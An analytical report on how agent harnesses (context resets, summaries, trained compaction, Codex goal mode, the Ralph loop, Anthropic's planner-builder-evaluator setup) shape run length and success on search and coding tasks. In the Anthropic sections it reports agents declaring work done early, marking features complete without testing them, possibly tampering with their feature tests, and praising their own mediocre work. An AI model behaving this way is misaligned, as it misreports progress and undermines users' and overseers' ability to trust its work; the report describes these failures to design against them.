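where q_j is the chance that attempt j fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. Suppose the first attempt fails half the time. If every later attempt had the same chance, three attempts would solve 87.5% of questions. But the questions that remain after a failure are harder on average. If the second attempt fails 70% of the time and the third 85%, three attempts solve only about 70%.

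A fresh attempt can also free an agent from a bad assumption. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that had to name the 2005 governor of a state with three given features, one of them the lowest population density in its country. The agent assumed the country was the United States and settled on Alaska, even though it had noticed that Alaska didn't meet the other two conditions. The correct answer was the governor of Arunachal Pradesh, in India. With its long search through American states still in context, an agent may keep searching there. Starting again with only the question gives it another chance to think of India.

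The formula leaves out wrong answers. Submitting one ends the run, so the harness cannot reset the agent. *AgentSwing* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits success into the chance that the agent gives an answer at all and the chance that an answer, once given, is correct. The paper tests several models with a cap of 400 steps. The table covers the BrowseComp questions on which every method had to intervene, 73 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 45 for Tongyi-DR, a smaller model trained for search.

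| Model | Method | Answered (%) | Correct when answered (%) | Solved (%) | Mean run length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Discard-all | 54.8 | 60.0 | 32.9 | 268 |
| | Summaries | 98.6 | 30.6 | 30.1 | 132 |
| | Keep last five steps | 72.6 | 43.4 | 31.5 | 184 |
| Tongyi-DR | Discard-all | 24.4 | 81.8 | 20.0 | 341 |
| | Summaries | 77.8 | 25.7 | 20.0 | 216 |
| | Keep last five steps | 93.3 | 21.4 | 20.0 | 153 |

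With Tongyi-DR, all three methods solved nine of the 45 questions, but discard-all took more than twice as many steps as keeping the last five steps. Most of the difference comes from runs that never produced an answer. Discard-all left 34 questions unanswered, and if each of those runs used its full 400 steps, they account for nearly 90% of all its steps. But discard-all gave only two wrong answers, while keeping the last five steps gave 33. A score that counts only correct answers doesn't show this difference, which matters to a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

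The rest of the harness also affects how long agents run. With summaries, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 132 steps in the table, compared with 364 in DeepSeek's own test, even though the table includes only the harder questions. Feng and colleagues triggered the summaries at 40% of the window instead of 80% and had a different model write them. The search tools may also have differed, so it isn't clear which change shortened the runs.

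Resets help only when an agent has enough steps. When Feng and colleagues set a low step cap, managing the history helped little, and some methods did worse than leaving it alone. An agent that reaches its cap soon after a reset has lost its earlier work and has had too few steps to replace it.

### What a reset throws away

Resetting the context does the clearest harm when the agent has to combine evidence from different parts of a search. Su and colleagues tested Gemini 3.5 Flash with a reset at 64,000 tokens that kept only the most recent context. On 200 BrowseComp questions, resets raised the score from 59.8% to 71.3%. On the picture-based questions of *BrowseComp-V³* (2026), they lowered it from 27.3% to 24.7%. That drop is small, but a method that kept the older images scored 31.7%, so the deleted evidence was apparently useful.

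Forgetting can also lengthen a run by making the agent repeat itself. In another test on 100 BrowseComp questions, Su and colleagues compared agents that saw only recent context with agents that also saw a picture of their older history. The agents without the older history made about 100 model calls per question, roughly a quarter more than the 79 the others made, but scored almost the same (62.9% versus 64.0%).

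Whether a reset helps depends on what the history contains then. Feng and colleagues describe a run in which, after 23 steps, the agent had made several wrong guesses about which rapper a question meant but had just found a promising clue. Resetting the context sent the agent back to broad searching, and summarizing it preserved one of the wrong guesses. Keeping only the last few steps preserved the clue, and the agent soon found the answer.

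The paper's own method, AgentSwing, tries to choose how to manage the context case by case. Each time context management is triggered, the harness makes three copies of the run, applies a different method to each and lets each continue for a few steps. The model then picks the most promising copy. With DeepSeek-V3.2, AgentSwing solved 62.5% of 200 BrowseComp questions, compared with 58.0% for discard-all and 43.5% with no management. On the harder questions in the table, its runs averaged 152 steps, far fewer than with discard-all, though the abandoned copies used some extra tokens. Better use of the history can therefore both raise the score and shorten the run.

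### Changing only the compaction threshold

Xia and colleagues provide direct evidence that a single harness setting can determine run length. They ran Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 100 BrowseComp questions five times, with a cap of 100 steps per run. Then they changed the number of tokens at which the harness summarizes the history.

| Harness summarizes at | Tool calls per run | Correct (%) | Gave up, or gave a wrong answer while unsure (%) | No answer (%) |
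|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 21.7 | 35.0 | 53.4 | 0.0 |
| 64,000 tokens | 41.7 | 45.0 | 20.2 | 16.0 |
| 48,000 tokens | 50.6 | 45.2 | 7.2 | 26.4 |
| 32,000 tokens | 57.7 | 46.6 | 2.4 | 38.0 |

With the same model, questions and step cap, runs with the lowest summary threshold made 2.7 times as many tool calls as runs without summaries. The count includes the summary calls, but they probably account for only a small part of the increase. Lowering the threshold for resets from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens also raised the average number of tool calls, from 29.8 to 40.8.

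In the runs without summaries, the agent quit before reaching the step cap and long before filling its 256,000-token context window. Summaries therefore lengthened these runs by keeping the agent from quitting, rather than by freeing space in a full window. DeepSeek's runs overflowed more often, perhaps because its window was half the size. The study's page-reading tool also saved a lot of space by returning only the relevant parts of each page.

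Xia and colleagues argue that agents quit when they can see a long record of failed searches, and that summaries shorten this record. The JetBrains researchers suggested a similar explanation for coding agents, but their experiment couldn't show whether it was right. The evidence for search agents is stronger. Among runs of similar length, those with more failed steps more often ended in giving up or an unsure wrong answer. Hard questions could cause both, so this comparison alone proves little. But when Xia and colleagues asked agents that had stopped this way to keep searching, up to twice per run, the share of runs that ended this way fell only from 53.4% to 53.0%, so the agents seem to have needed a shorter history more than a prompt to continue.

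By contrast, in an earlier experiment from *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), a single push to continue more than doubled GLM-4.5's tool use and raised its BrowseComp score from 19% to 27%. GLM-4.5 is an older model and may have stopped before it had searched much, in which case a push to continue would help more.

The threshold test also shows that the benefit of longer runs can fade quickly. Summarizing at 64,000 tokens added 20 tool calls and 10 points of accuracy. Lowering the threshold to 32,000 added another 16 calls but only 1.6 points, a gain within the variation between repeated tests.

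Many of the later calls were made in runs that never produced an answer. At the lowest threshold, 38% of runs ended this way, almost certainly because they reached the step cap. If those runs made one tool call per step, they made about two thirds of all the tool calls, and the other runs averaged only about 32 each. The step cap had become the binding limit, so a higher cap might have let some of the unfinished runs reach an answer.

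Tests with higher step caps suggest that search agents can solve more questions by continuing for longer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used a cap of 1,000 steps on the full benchmark and compared methods for handling a full context window on 200 of its questions. Agents using summaries solved 57.0% in an average of 131 steps, while those using discard-all solved 66.0% in 302. Each extra percentage point therefore took about 19 more steps per question. In *BrowseComp-V³*, a higher step cap helped a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters more than one with 8 billion.

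An answer that takes a long run to reach is still more likely to be wrong. *DeepDive* (2025) found that its agent's score rose steadily with the cap on tool calls, but that when the agent tried a question several times, the answers it reached in fewer calls tended to be more accurate. A higher cap helps because the agent can get some questions right that it would otherwise have missed, even if many of its late answers are wrong.

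### Smaller gains on harder questions

The best BrowseComp scores rose from about 30% to over 90% in ten months, so Zhao and colleagues built a harder test, LoHoSearch. A program assembled its 544 questions from links between more than seven million Wikipedia entries. The program chose obscure entries and clues that fit many candidates, so the agent has more to rule out. The best model they tested, GPT-5.5, solved 34.7% of the questions.

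They also compared ways of managing the history on both tests, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a 200,000-token window and a trigger at 80% of that limit. In some versions, the harness checked whether an answer met all the conditions in the question before the agent could submit it.

| Method | BrowseComp (%) | LoHoSearch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 10.0 |
| Summaries | 63.9 | 11.3 |
| Discard-all | 67.1 | 12.4 |
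| Summaries and check | 67.8 | 15.4 |
| Discard-all and check | 72.9 | 16.8 |

The best combination, discard-all plus the check, gained 14.0 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on LoHoSearch. Discard-all contributed 2.4 of those 6.8 points, and the check added the other 4.4. The agent solved two thirds more LoHoSearch questions than before, a larger proportional gain than on BrowseComp. But the gain equals only about 8% of the LoHoSearch questions it had missed, compared with 34% on BrowseComp.

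One likely reason is that each attempt requires more work. Successful LoHoSearch runs averaged 61 tool calls, compared with 35 on BrowseComp. If an agent needs most of its context window to rule out wrong candidates, it must start that work again after a reset, with the same amount of space.

Repeated attempts also helped less than the single-run score would suggest. When Zhao and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each question, a single run solved 9.3% of the questions, and at least one of the 16 runs was correct for 38.3%. If every attempt at every question had the same independent 9.3% chance of success, the second figure would be 79%. After the first attempt, each further one solved on average only about 2.5% of the questions still unsolved. The agent also has to recognize the right answer among its attempts. Choosing the answer with the model's highest stated confidence gave a score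 of 24.6%, about 2.6 times the single-run score for 16 times as many runs.

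## OpenAI Codex: trained compaction, goal mode and measured running time

The search-agent tests changed only the harness, but OpenAI has also trained a model to suit its harness. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max became the default model in Codex on 19 November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), it was the company's first model "natively trained" to work across several context windows through compaction, and it worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations.

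### A model trained for compaction

Codex compacts the history whenever the context window fills up. Other harnesses already did this, but OpenAI also trained the model to work this way, which was new. OpenAI doesn't describe the training in detail, but it could teach a model what to include in a summary and how to continue without the missing details, skills that matter only when a harness compacts the history.

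This makes it hard to tell whether a longer run is due to the model or the harness. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary model fills its context window after 40 minutes, and with compaction it works for another 20 minutes before it loses track of the task. A model trained for compaction fills its window just as fast, but it can work for three hours if the harness compacts its history.

| | Harness without compaction | Harness with compaction |
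|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Trained model | 40 minutes | 180 minutes |

If the developers add compaction first, it adds 20 minutes of running time, and training the model then adds another 120. In the reverse order, training adds nothing and compaction adds all 140. With step caps and budgets, the order of changes matters because one limit can hide another. Here it matters because 120 of the 140 minutes require both compaction and training, so lifting every other limit first would not settle how much of the gain to attribute to each.

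OpenAI's published scores don't separate the two either. The new model scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 73.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex. On SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance software jobs, the score rose from 66.3% to 79.9%. But OpenAI ran the new model with compaction on and at a new, higher effort level, so at least two things changed besides the training. Compaction probably contributed little to the SWE-bench gain, since agents in other tests on those tasks usually finished with plenty of room left in their context windows.

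### OpenAI's 24 hours and METR's 2 hours 42 minutes

METR tested the same model and put its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which it called an on-trend improvement. The 80% time horizon rose from 26 to 30 minutes.

OpenAI's figure is almost nine times METR's, but OpenAI measured how long the agent ran, while METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take humans. OpenAI also reported its longest runs and did not give a success rate or describe most of the tasks. The difference is therefore not evidence that the 24-hour runs went far beyond what the model could do, or that OpenAI exaggerated.

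The two figures are even compatible if the long runs were on very long tasks. METR's 50% and 80% points imply roughly this curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / 162)^0.82)

For a task that takes a person 24 hours, the formula gives a success rate of about 14%. This estimate is rough because it extends the curve well past most of METR's tasks. But at that rate, a company that started many long runs would see some succeed, and those would make good examples for a launch announcement.

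The comparison shows that a model can gain the ability to run for a day without a comparable increase in the difficulty of the tasks it can do. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% time horizon grew by 18%. The new model's 95% interval is wide, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, but much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and affects both models alike. For example, when METR removed seven faulty tasks, the new model's time horizon rose to 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5's rose by the same proportion.

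METR also allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, and found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. More running time would therefore have turned few failures into successes on these tasks. That might not hold for a week-long rewrite of a large program, because METR's set has few tasks of that size. Even a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any agent achieved on each task would have had a time horizon of only about 10 hours.

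METR's main result comes from its own harness, so it doesn't test the trained compaction directly. In preliminary runs, neither Codex nor a simple harness with compaction did better than METR's harness. METR published its findings under an agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the text, though OpenAI would have had little reason to add a finding that its heavily promoted model was only on trend.

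### The Ralph loop

Compaction keeps a run going when the context window fills up. It doesn't help when the agent ends the run normally by sending a closing message before the job is finished. Programmers had already found a crude remedy, called the Ralph loop after Ralph Wiggum from *The Simpsons*. A few lines of script start the agent with a prompt, wait until it stops, and start it again with the same prompt.

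The engineer Geoffrey Huntley came up with the Ralph Wiggum loop. According to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*, Huntley showed it to about 15 engineers in San Francisco on 19 June 2025, along with a livestream of an agent writing code overnight in Australia. A blog post with the script followed in July.

The Ralph Wiggum loop restarts the agent with an empty history each time, so the agent has to find its earlier progress in the project's files. *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Dev Interrupted's interview with Huntley, describes avoiding compaction as one of the method's aims. DreamHost likewise stresses that the agent should see the raw output of failed tests and that the model should not decide what to remember. OpenAI took nearly the opposite approach with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has to rely on what a summary preserves.

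The simplest form of the Ralph loop cannot detect when the job is done. It keeps restarting the agent, even after the work is finished, until a person or a spending limit stops it.

### How goal mode works

OpenAI added goal mode, its own version of the loop, to Codex's command-line program on 30 April 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*). It was experimental until its general release on 21 May, when OpenAI announced that goal mode had "graduated from an experiment" (quoted by the Japanese technology site gihyo.jp, 2026). *Codex CLI v0.133* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the same date and adds that goals were now on by default in the command-line version. Some desktop app users still had to switch them on.

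A user types `/goal` followed by an objective. According to OpenAI, Codex uses this text as both the first prompt and the criterion for stopping. *Codex Source Dive (II)*, luna-shi's reading of the program's public source code, gives the example of making an online checkout respond within 120 milliseconds in 95% of cases on a benchmark, without breaking any tests.

Codex then saves the objective in a small database. According to 60ke's *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, another reading of the source code, the record also holds a status, an optional token budget, and the tokens and seconds used so far. The objective can be up to 4,000 characters long. Because it is stored outside the history, compaction can't shorten or distort it, and it survives a restart of the program.

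An ordinary run ends when the agent sends a message without a tool call. In goal mode, the harness first checks that the goal is still active and that the user hasn't sent anything in the meantime. If both are true, it adds a hidden message to the history and starts the agent again. That message repeats the objective, gives the number of tokens left, and contains instructions to keep working toward the full objective instead of an easier one.

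Each of these stretches of work counts as a turn in Codex's code, even though nobody types anything between them. A log that uses this definition could record a six-hour run as a dozen half-hour turns.

The agent can end the run by marking the goal as complete with a specific tool call. It must first carry out an audit described in the hidden message. It should treat completion as unproven, derive concrete requirements from the objective and check them against the current state of the project. The audit must "prove completion, not merely fail to find obvious remaining work".

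The same model does the work and audits it, so the audit can miss the model's mistaken beliefs about the code. A failing benchmark is harder to overlook than a vague sense that something is missing, which is probably why OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends objectives with a clear test, such as moving a program to a new framework while keeping every screen unchanged. It also advises against using a goal for a list of unrelated jobs.

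Normally the agent stops unless it requests another action, but in goal mode it continues until it declares the work finished or something else stops it. If each stretch of work lasts 20 minutes and has a one-in-four chance of finishing the job, a run lasts 20 minutes without a goal and 80 minutes on average with one. A user without a goal could get the same work done by typing "continue" after every stretch, as with Cursor's old step caps, but it would be split into an average of four 20-minute turns.

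### Budgets, obstacles and other exits

A goal can have six states. The table follows 60ke's and luna-shi's accounts of the code.

| State | Who or what sets it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Active | User, by setting or resuming a goal | A new stretch starts whenever the agent stops |
| Paused | User | Codex waits until the user resumes the goal |
| Complete | Agent | The run ends |
| Blocked | Agent | The run ends with the objective unmet |
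| Budget-limited | Harness | The agent wraps up |
| Usage-limited | Harness, when the account's allowance runs out | Codex starts no new stretches |

The agent should mark a goal as blocked only after the same obstacle has come up in at least three stretches in a row. This keeps it from giving up at the first difficulty, but lengthens runs that can't succeed, such as a job that needs a password nobody has supplied. To limit the waste, if the agent makes no tool calls in a stretch that the harness started, the harness doesn't start another until something else happens. An agent that only repeats that it needs the password therefore stops sooner than one that keeps looking for a way around the problem.

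OpenAI seems to have added the blocked state after the first version. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) describes the code that OpenAI's programmers wrote between 16 and 25 April, which had only four states. In that version, the agent could declare success but could not report that it was stuck.

patleeman also concludes that the harness restarts the agent only once for each outside trigger. The two other readings describe repeated restarts, and so does OpenAI's guide, which tells users to expect many hours of work without any input from them. patleeman may have misread the code or seen an early form of it.

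*Goal Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the token budget as advisory. When the agent uses up the budget, the harness sends it another hidden message with instructions to start nothing substantial, summarize its progress and suggest a next step. The wrap-up also uses tokens, so the total can exceed the budget. In a small simulation that 60ke wrote, a goal with a budget of 5,000 tokens used 5,600.

Running out of tokens also doesn't count as completing the goal. If the checkout in luna-shi's example has gone from 180 to 130 milliseconds by then, Codex records the goal as budget-limited.

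*Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, August 2026) describes how OpenAI was adding a token budget shared by the main agent and all its subagents, with reminders as token use approaches the limit. This budget is separate from a goal's budget. Before that, Codex had no single budget that covered all the agents.

Other additions to Codex also help runs continue. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* describes scheduling the agent to return to the same conversation at intervals until a condition is met. Since 10 November 2026, the Codex app has also automatically resumed recent local chats when the user reopens it after a crash, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

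### A goal that used up its allowance

With compaction and goal mode, the limit on how long an agent runs can be the user's subscription. *Codex CLI /goal Auto-Compacts Context, Continues Past Usage Limits* summarizes one person's test of a job divided into phases on the $20 plan. The agent's context window of about 258,000 tokens filled up after 23.5 minutes, during the sixth phase, and Codex compacted the history without warning. The agent then listed the project's files again, checked the state of the code and continued, helped by a written plan it could reread.

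After 37 minutes, the user had used up the allowance for that five-hour period. The agent had finished eight phases and all the tests passed, and Codex let it complete the final audit. On the next goal, the agent could still do some work, but the automatic approval of risky commands needed separate model calls, which now failed. Codex therefore refused the commands, and the goal stayed unfinished.

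This is a single second-hand report, and another job could use up the allowance faster or slower. At the same pace, the subscriber could run an agent for 37 minutes out of every 300, or about three hours a day, and a weekly limit would reduce that further. Neither better compaction nor a more persistent agent would raise that total. A subscription with 20 times the allowance, the largest listed for individuals in OpenAI's *Codex Manual* in June 2026, would allow about 59 hours of running time a day, spread over several agents.

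### How OpenAI counts running time

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how long Codex ran for each user per day. Among OpenAI employees who used it on 11 June 2026, the median was 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, up nearly 88% since 7 April.

Johnston and colleagues add up the running time of all the turns a user starts on a given day, including those that overlap, so three agents that each work for eight hours count as 24 hours. A total of 71 hours equals about three agents running day and night, or about nine running for an eight-hour working day. They assign each turn to the day it began, so a turn that starts on Friday evening and lasts until Sunday counts entirely toward Friday.

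The running time measured within a turn includes gaps of up to 30 minutes between the model's responses. Longer gaps are left out entirely because they usually mean that the agent is waiting for the user, so a test suite that takes 31 minutes doesn't count at all. The result includes a good deal of time in which the model did nothing, but it is less likely to be inflated by idle agents than Jellyfish's figures for Claude Code.

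The method also leaves out work started by a script. Someone who ran Codex in a scripted Ralph loop in March and switched to goal mode in May could appear to have started running agents for hours in May, even though only the way of restarting them had changed. It is unknown how many employees did this, but people with a use for long runs are the most likely to have built such a loop.

Adding up the turns has one advantage for studying goal mode. It makes no difference to the total whether a log splits a six-hour run into twelve pieces, so the change in how Codex starts its turns can't by itself produce the growth. But the 99th percentile went from roughly 38 hours to 71, and very different changes could have led there:

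| What changed (invented cases) | Turns a day | Average length of a turn | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 7 April | 76 | 30 min | 38 hours |
| More turns | 142 | 30 min | 71 hours |
| Longer turns | 76 | 56 min | 71 hours |
| Some of both | 104 | 41 min | 71 hours |

Employees often run agents side by side, which makes the second row plausible. In the week before 11 June, 28.6% of OpenAI's users had five or more agents working at once at some point, and only 10.7% never ran more than one at a time. Johnston and colleagues don't report how these shares changed from April to June, so the growth could have come mainly from more parallel work, without individual runs getting longer.

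Daily hours also rose among users at lower percentiles, who added fewer hours than the heaviest users but had a larger proportional increase. In Claude Code, by contrast, the median turn stayed the same length while the longest turns nearly doubled. Part of the difference arises because the Codex figures are daily totals, which rise when people use an agent more often, even if their turns get no longer.

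### Goal mode arrived in the middle

OpenAI's measurements covered 65 days. OpenAI released goal mode as an experiment on day 23 and to everyone on day 44, so the data seem to allow a before-and-after comparison. If long unattended runs drove the increase, the heaviest users' total should have grown faster once they could set goals.

A faster rise in May could reflect goal mode, the new model or the wider range of work Codex could do, since these changes came in the same weeks. OpenAI's *Codex for almost everything* describes a major update on 16 April that extended the agent to more kinds of work and let it operate other programs on a Mac. Willison noted on 30 April, the day goal mode first came out, that GPT-5.5 was generally available.

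OpenAI employees may have started using goal mode and the new model before the public did. Goal mode was in the code by 25 April, behind a setting that was off by default but that employees could have turned on, and companies tend to try new models on their own staff first. If they did start early, the release dates would put the beginning of the effect inside OpenAI too late.

Johnston and colleagues also report that in departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of the text AI produced for employees rose from about 20% in early April to 75% within a month. OpenAI had been running training sessions and encouraging every department to use the tool. Wider adoption could explain why the lower percentiles grew so quickly, since people who had barely used an agent began to use one every day. It explains less about the 99th percentile, where most users had probably adopted Codex long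 before.

### OpenAI's staff compared with its customers

Over the same period, 99th-percentile daily running time in Codex grew by about 50% among individual users outside OpenAI and 25% among users in outside organizations, compared with 88% among OpenAI employees. All three groups could use similar software and models. If those lengthened everyone's running time in the same proportion, they could account for at most 25% growth, and something else would have to explain the remaining factor of 1.5 among employees (1.25 × 1.5 = 1.88).

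That calculation assumes the software affects everyone equally, and the subscription test shows why it might not. OpenAI's employees have no usage limits, so a feature that keeps an agent going adds hours of agent work. A subscriber who has used up their allowance gets nothing from it until the next period begins. The harness could therefore account for much of the extra growth inside OpenAI, even though customers had the same one.

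But usage limits alone don't explain the pattern very well. Individuals mostly have plans with fixed allowances, while many organizations can pay for more. If allowances had been the main constraint, organizations should have grown faster, but they grew half as much as individuals. Paying for every token may restrain companies more than fixed allowances restrain individuals. Companies may also have rules about what an agent can do unattended, and their heaviest users may have started from a higher level.

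New users also make the comparison harder. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June, and most of the new users were outside OpenAI. As with Claude Code, adding lighter users can lower the top percentiles, so the outside figures may understate how much existing customers increased their use. This effect is probably smaller inside OpenAI, where nearly everyone already had Codex.

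Finally, employees have different habits. About two thirds of outside users never had two agents working at once during the week before 11 June. In a week, 96.2% of employees used skills, which are reusable sets of instructions for recurring jobs, compared with 25.7% of individual users and 30.4% of users in organizations. Someone with a tested set of instructions can start a long job with one line and turn to something else. Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on the model's capability, people would use it similarly wherever it was available. The large gap between employees and customers is good evidence that other factors matter, but it compares their use at only one moment. A better model could still have caused much of the growth over time, with the most benefit going to people who had the right habits.

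OpenAI could separate some of these causes with its existing records by following the same employees from April to June and comparing the length of individual runs with and without a goal. But people would choose goal mode for their longest jobs, so runs with goals would be longer even if the feature had no effect. OpenAI could avoid that problem by switching the feature on for a random selection of accounts. The three weeks in which goal mode was experimental would have been a good time to do this.

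The study's best evidence that users changed what they asked for is the growth in task size. A model estimated how long an experienced person would need for each request in a sample from individual users. The share of these users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. People may have trusted the agent with bigger jobs, or found that the newer models could handle them.

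The share can also rise without any change in the typical request. If one request in 100 is that large, about 10% of people who make ten requests in a month will make at least one of that size, compared with 39% of those who make fifty. Some of the twelvefold increase may therefore come from people using Codex more.

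## Anthropic's harnesses for runs of several hours

In a Ralph loop, the agent has to work out from the project's files how far it got last time. Anthropic developed a more organized version in which each session leaves notes for the next. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the problem to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift.

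Anthropic found that compaction wasn't enough to replace such notes, although in theory it lets one agent carry on indefinitely. Anthropic ran Opus 4.5 in a loop on the Agent SDK, with compaction and only a brief request such as "build a clone of claude.ai" (Anthropic's chat website). Claude tried to build everything at once and ran out of context in the middle of a feature. In the next session it had to guess what had happened, which lengthened the run without advancing the work. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that much of the app already existed and declare the job done, which cut the run short.

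### A progress file and one feature at a time

In Anthropic's design, the first session only sets up the project. Claude writes a script that starts the app, a progress file, and a list of everything the app should do. For the claude.ai clone, the list had more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat. Each entry included steps for testing the feature and a mark showing that it didn't work yet.

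Every later session starts with an empty history and follows the same routine:

1. Claude reads the progress file and the recent commits to find out what earlier sessions did.
2. It picks the most important unfinished feature from the list.
3. It starts the app with the script and checks that the basic functions still work, so that it can repair any damage before adding to it.
4. It builds the one feature it picked.
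5. It tests the feature in a web browser, as a user would, and marks it as working only if it passes.
6. It commits the code and updates the progress file.

Working on one feature at a time keeps Claude from running out of context with several features half-built. The feature list makes it harder for Claude to declare the job done early, because it can see in each new session how many features still fail. Claude might also try to shorten the list, so the prompt tells it in strong terms not to delete or rewrite the tests. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, after finding that Claude was less likely to tamper with JSON than with ordinary text.

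The browser test is needed because Claude often marked a feature as complete after checking the code, even though the feature didn't work for a user. Anthropic reports that browser tools improved results dramatically. However, Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes, so features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

All the sessions used the same tools and harness, and the first differed only in its opening prompt. The improvement therefore came from instructions and files rather than a higher limit. The instructions and files lengthen a run by changing what the agent accepts as finished, much as the audit in Codex's goal mode does. Anthropic gives no run lengths, costs or success rates for this design, so it's impossible to say how much longer the runs became.

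### Wrapping up early as the context fills

Anthropic's earlier tests with Sonnet 4.5 gave another reason to start each session afresh. As the model approached what it estimated to be the end of its context window, it began to wrap up the job even if it was unfinished. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) calls this "context anxiety".

A context window can therefore end a run without filling up. Suppose the window would fill after 40 minutes, but the agent sends a closing message after 35 because it is running low on space. The log shows an ordinary finish with space left in the window, so the window doesn't appear to have limited the run. Only someone who reads the agent's messages or checks the unfinished work would find out that it did.

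Compaction wasn't enough to fix this in Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says the reason is that the same agent continues with a shortened history and never gets a fresh start. Anthropic doesn't elaborate, but the timing may matter. A harness usually compacts when the history is long, so the agent keeps returning to the point where it tends to wrap up. A summary written at that point may also describe the job as nearly finished.

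Anthropic therefore used context resets and gave each new agent a written handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. Resets kept Sonnet 4.5 on task, but they made the harness more complicated and used extra time and tokens. The handoff must also contain everything the next agent needs. Search agents often do better when they discard all their findings and start again, but an agent building an app would lose more by doing so, so its progress must be saved in the code and the notes.

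Opus 4.5 largely stopped wrapping up early, and Anthropic dropped the resets. In its next harness, each agent worked in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes the stronger claim that with Opus 4.5 in the same harness, the behavior was gone and the resets had become "dead weight".

The November finding that Opus 4.5 fell short even with compaction came from a setup where Claude had only a one-line request, with no feature list or separate tester. It failed by attempting too much or declaring success too early. The new harness supplied a plan and a tester, which may explain the apparent conflict between the two results. Anthropic hasn't published figures on how often either model wrapped up early, or a test of Opus 4.5 on the same job with and without resets.

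If Anthropic is right, the resets and the newer model were substitutes. In a hypothetical example, the old model works for 30 minutes with compaction and two hours with resets, and the new model works for two hours either way. Whichever change the developers make first adds 90 minutes, and the other adds nothing. By contrast, most of the gain from OpenAI's trained compaction needed both the model and the harness.

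### A planner, a builder and an evaluator

The March harness divides the work among three agents. The planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product description. Anthropic prompted it to be ambitious but to leave out technical details, because a mistake in them would carry over into everything built on them.

The builder, which Anthropic calls the generator, then writes the app one feature at a time from the plan, in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to check it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. The two exchange files until they agree on what "done" means. After the sprint, the evaluator clicks through the running app, looks for bugs and grades the result. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the sprint fails and the builder gets a report on what to fix.

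Anthropic separated the evaluator from the builder because agents tended to praise their own work, even when it was plainly mediocre. The separate evaluator was also lenient at first. It found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Its developer read its logs, looked for judgments they disagreed with, and rewrote its instructions several times before the grades became reasonable. Tuning a separate evaluator was still easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

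To test the harness, Anthropic gave the same one-sentence request to a single agent and to the full harness, both using Opus 4.5. The request was for a retro video game maker with level and character editors and a mode for playing the games.

| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Cost per hour | $27 | $33 |
| Result | The editors opened, but the characters didn't respond to the controls | A playable game, with faulty physics and a wall the player couldn't get past |

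The full harness ran 18 times as long and cost about 22 times as much. Its cost per hour was only about a quarter higher, so nearly all the extra cost came from the longer running time.

Both runs used the same model, and Anthropic mentions no step cap or timeout that stopped the single agent. It presumably stopped because it treated the work as finished. The other run had a larger job, because the planner had turned the request into 16 features over ten sprints, including animation, music, an AI level designer and a way to share finished games. A sprint took 36 minutes on average, almost twice as long as the entire single-agent run.

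The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the six hours came from the larger plan and how much from checking and repairs. Giving the single agent the planner's 16-feature description would help separate the two effects. Another useful test would be to spend the same $200 on 22 single-agent attempts and keep the best one, since some might well produce a playable game.

Anthropic reports one run of each kind, and the person who judged them had built the harness. Bias probably didn't decide the result, because a game that doesn't respond to the controls is clearly worse than one that works. But chance could have decided it, since a single bug in the connection between the characters and the game broke the cheaper version.

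In a related experiment on web page design, the harness fixed the amount of work more directly by having the builder and evaluator go through 5 to 15 rounds of design and criticism, which took up to four hours. In one run, the builder replaced a conventional museum website with a three-dimensional gallery in the tenth round. Scores generally rose before levelling off, but the developer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one, so some later rounds lengthened the run without improving the design.

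### What Anthropic removed, and what it kept

Anthropic wanted a simpler harness because the full one was slow and expensive. An early attempt to remove many parts at once made the results worse, and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. The developer then removed one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work.

With Opus 4.6, Anthropic removed the sprints, so the builder worked through the whole plan before the evaluator checked the app. Anthropic kept the planner because without it the builder started coding immediately and produced an app with fewer features.

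Anthropic tried the simpler harness on a request for a music production program that runs in a web browser:

| Phase | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 5 min | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 h 7 min | $71.08 |
| First check | 9 min | $3.24 |
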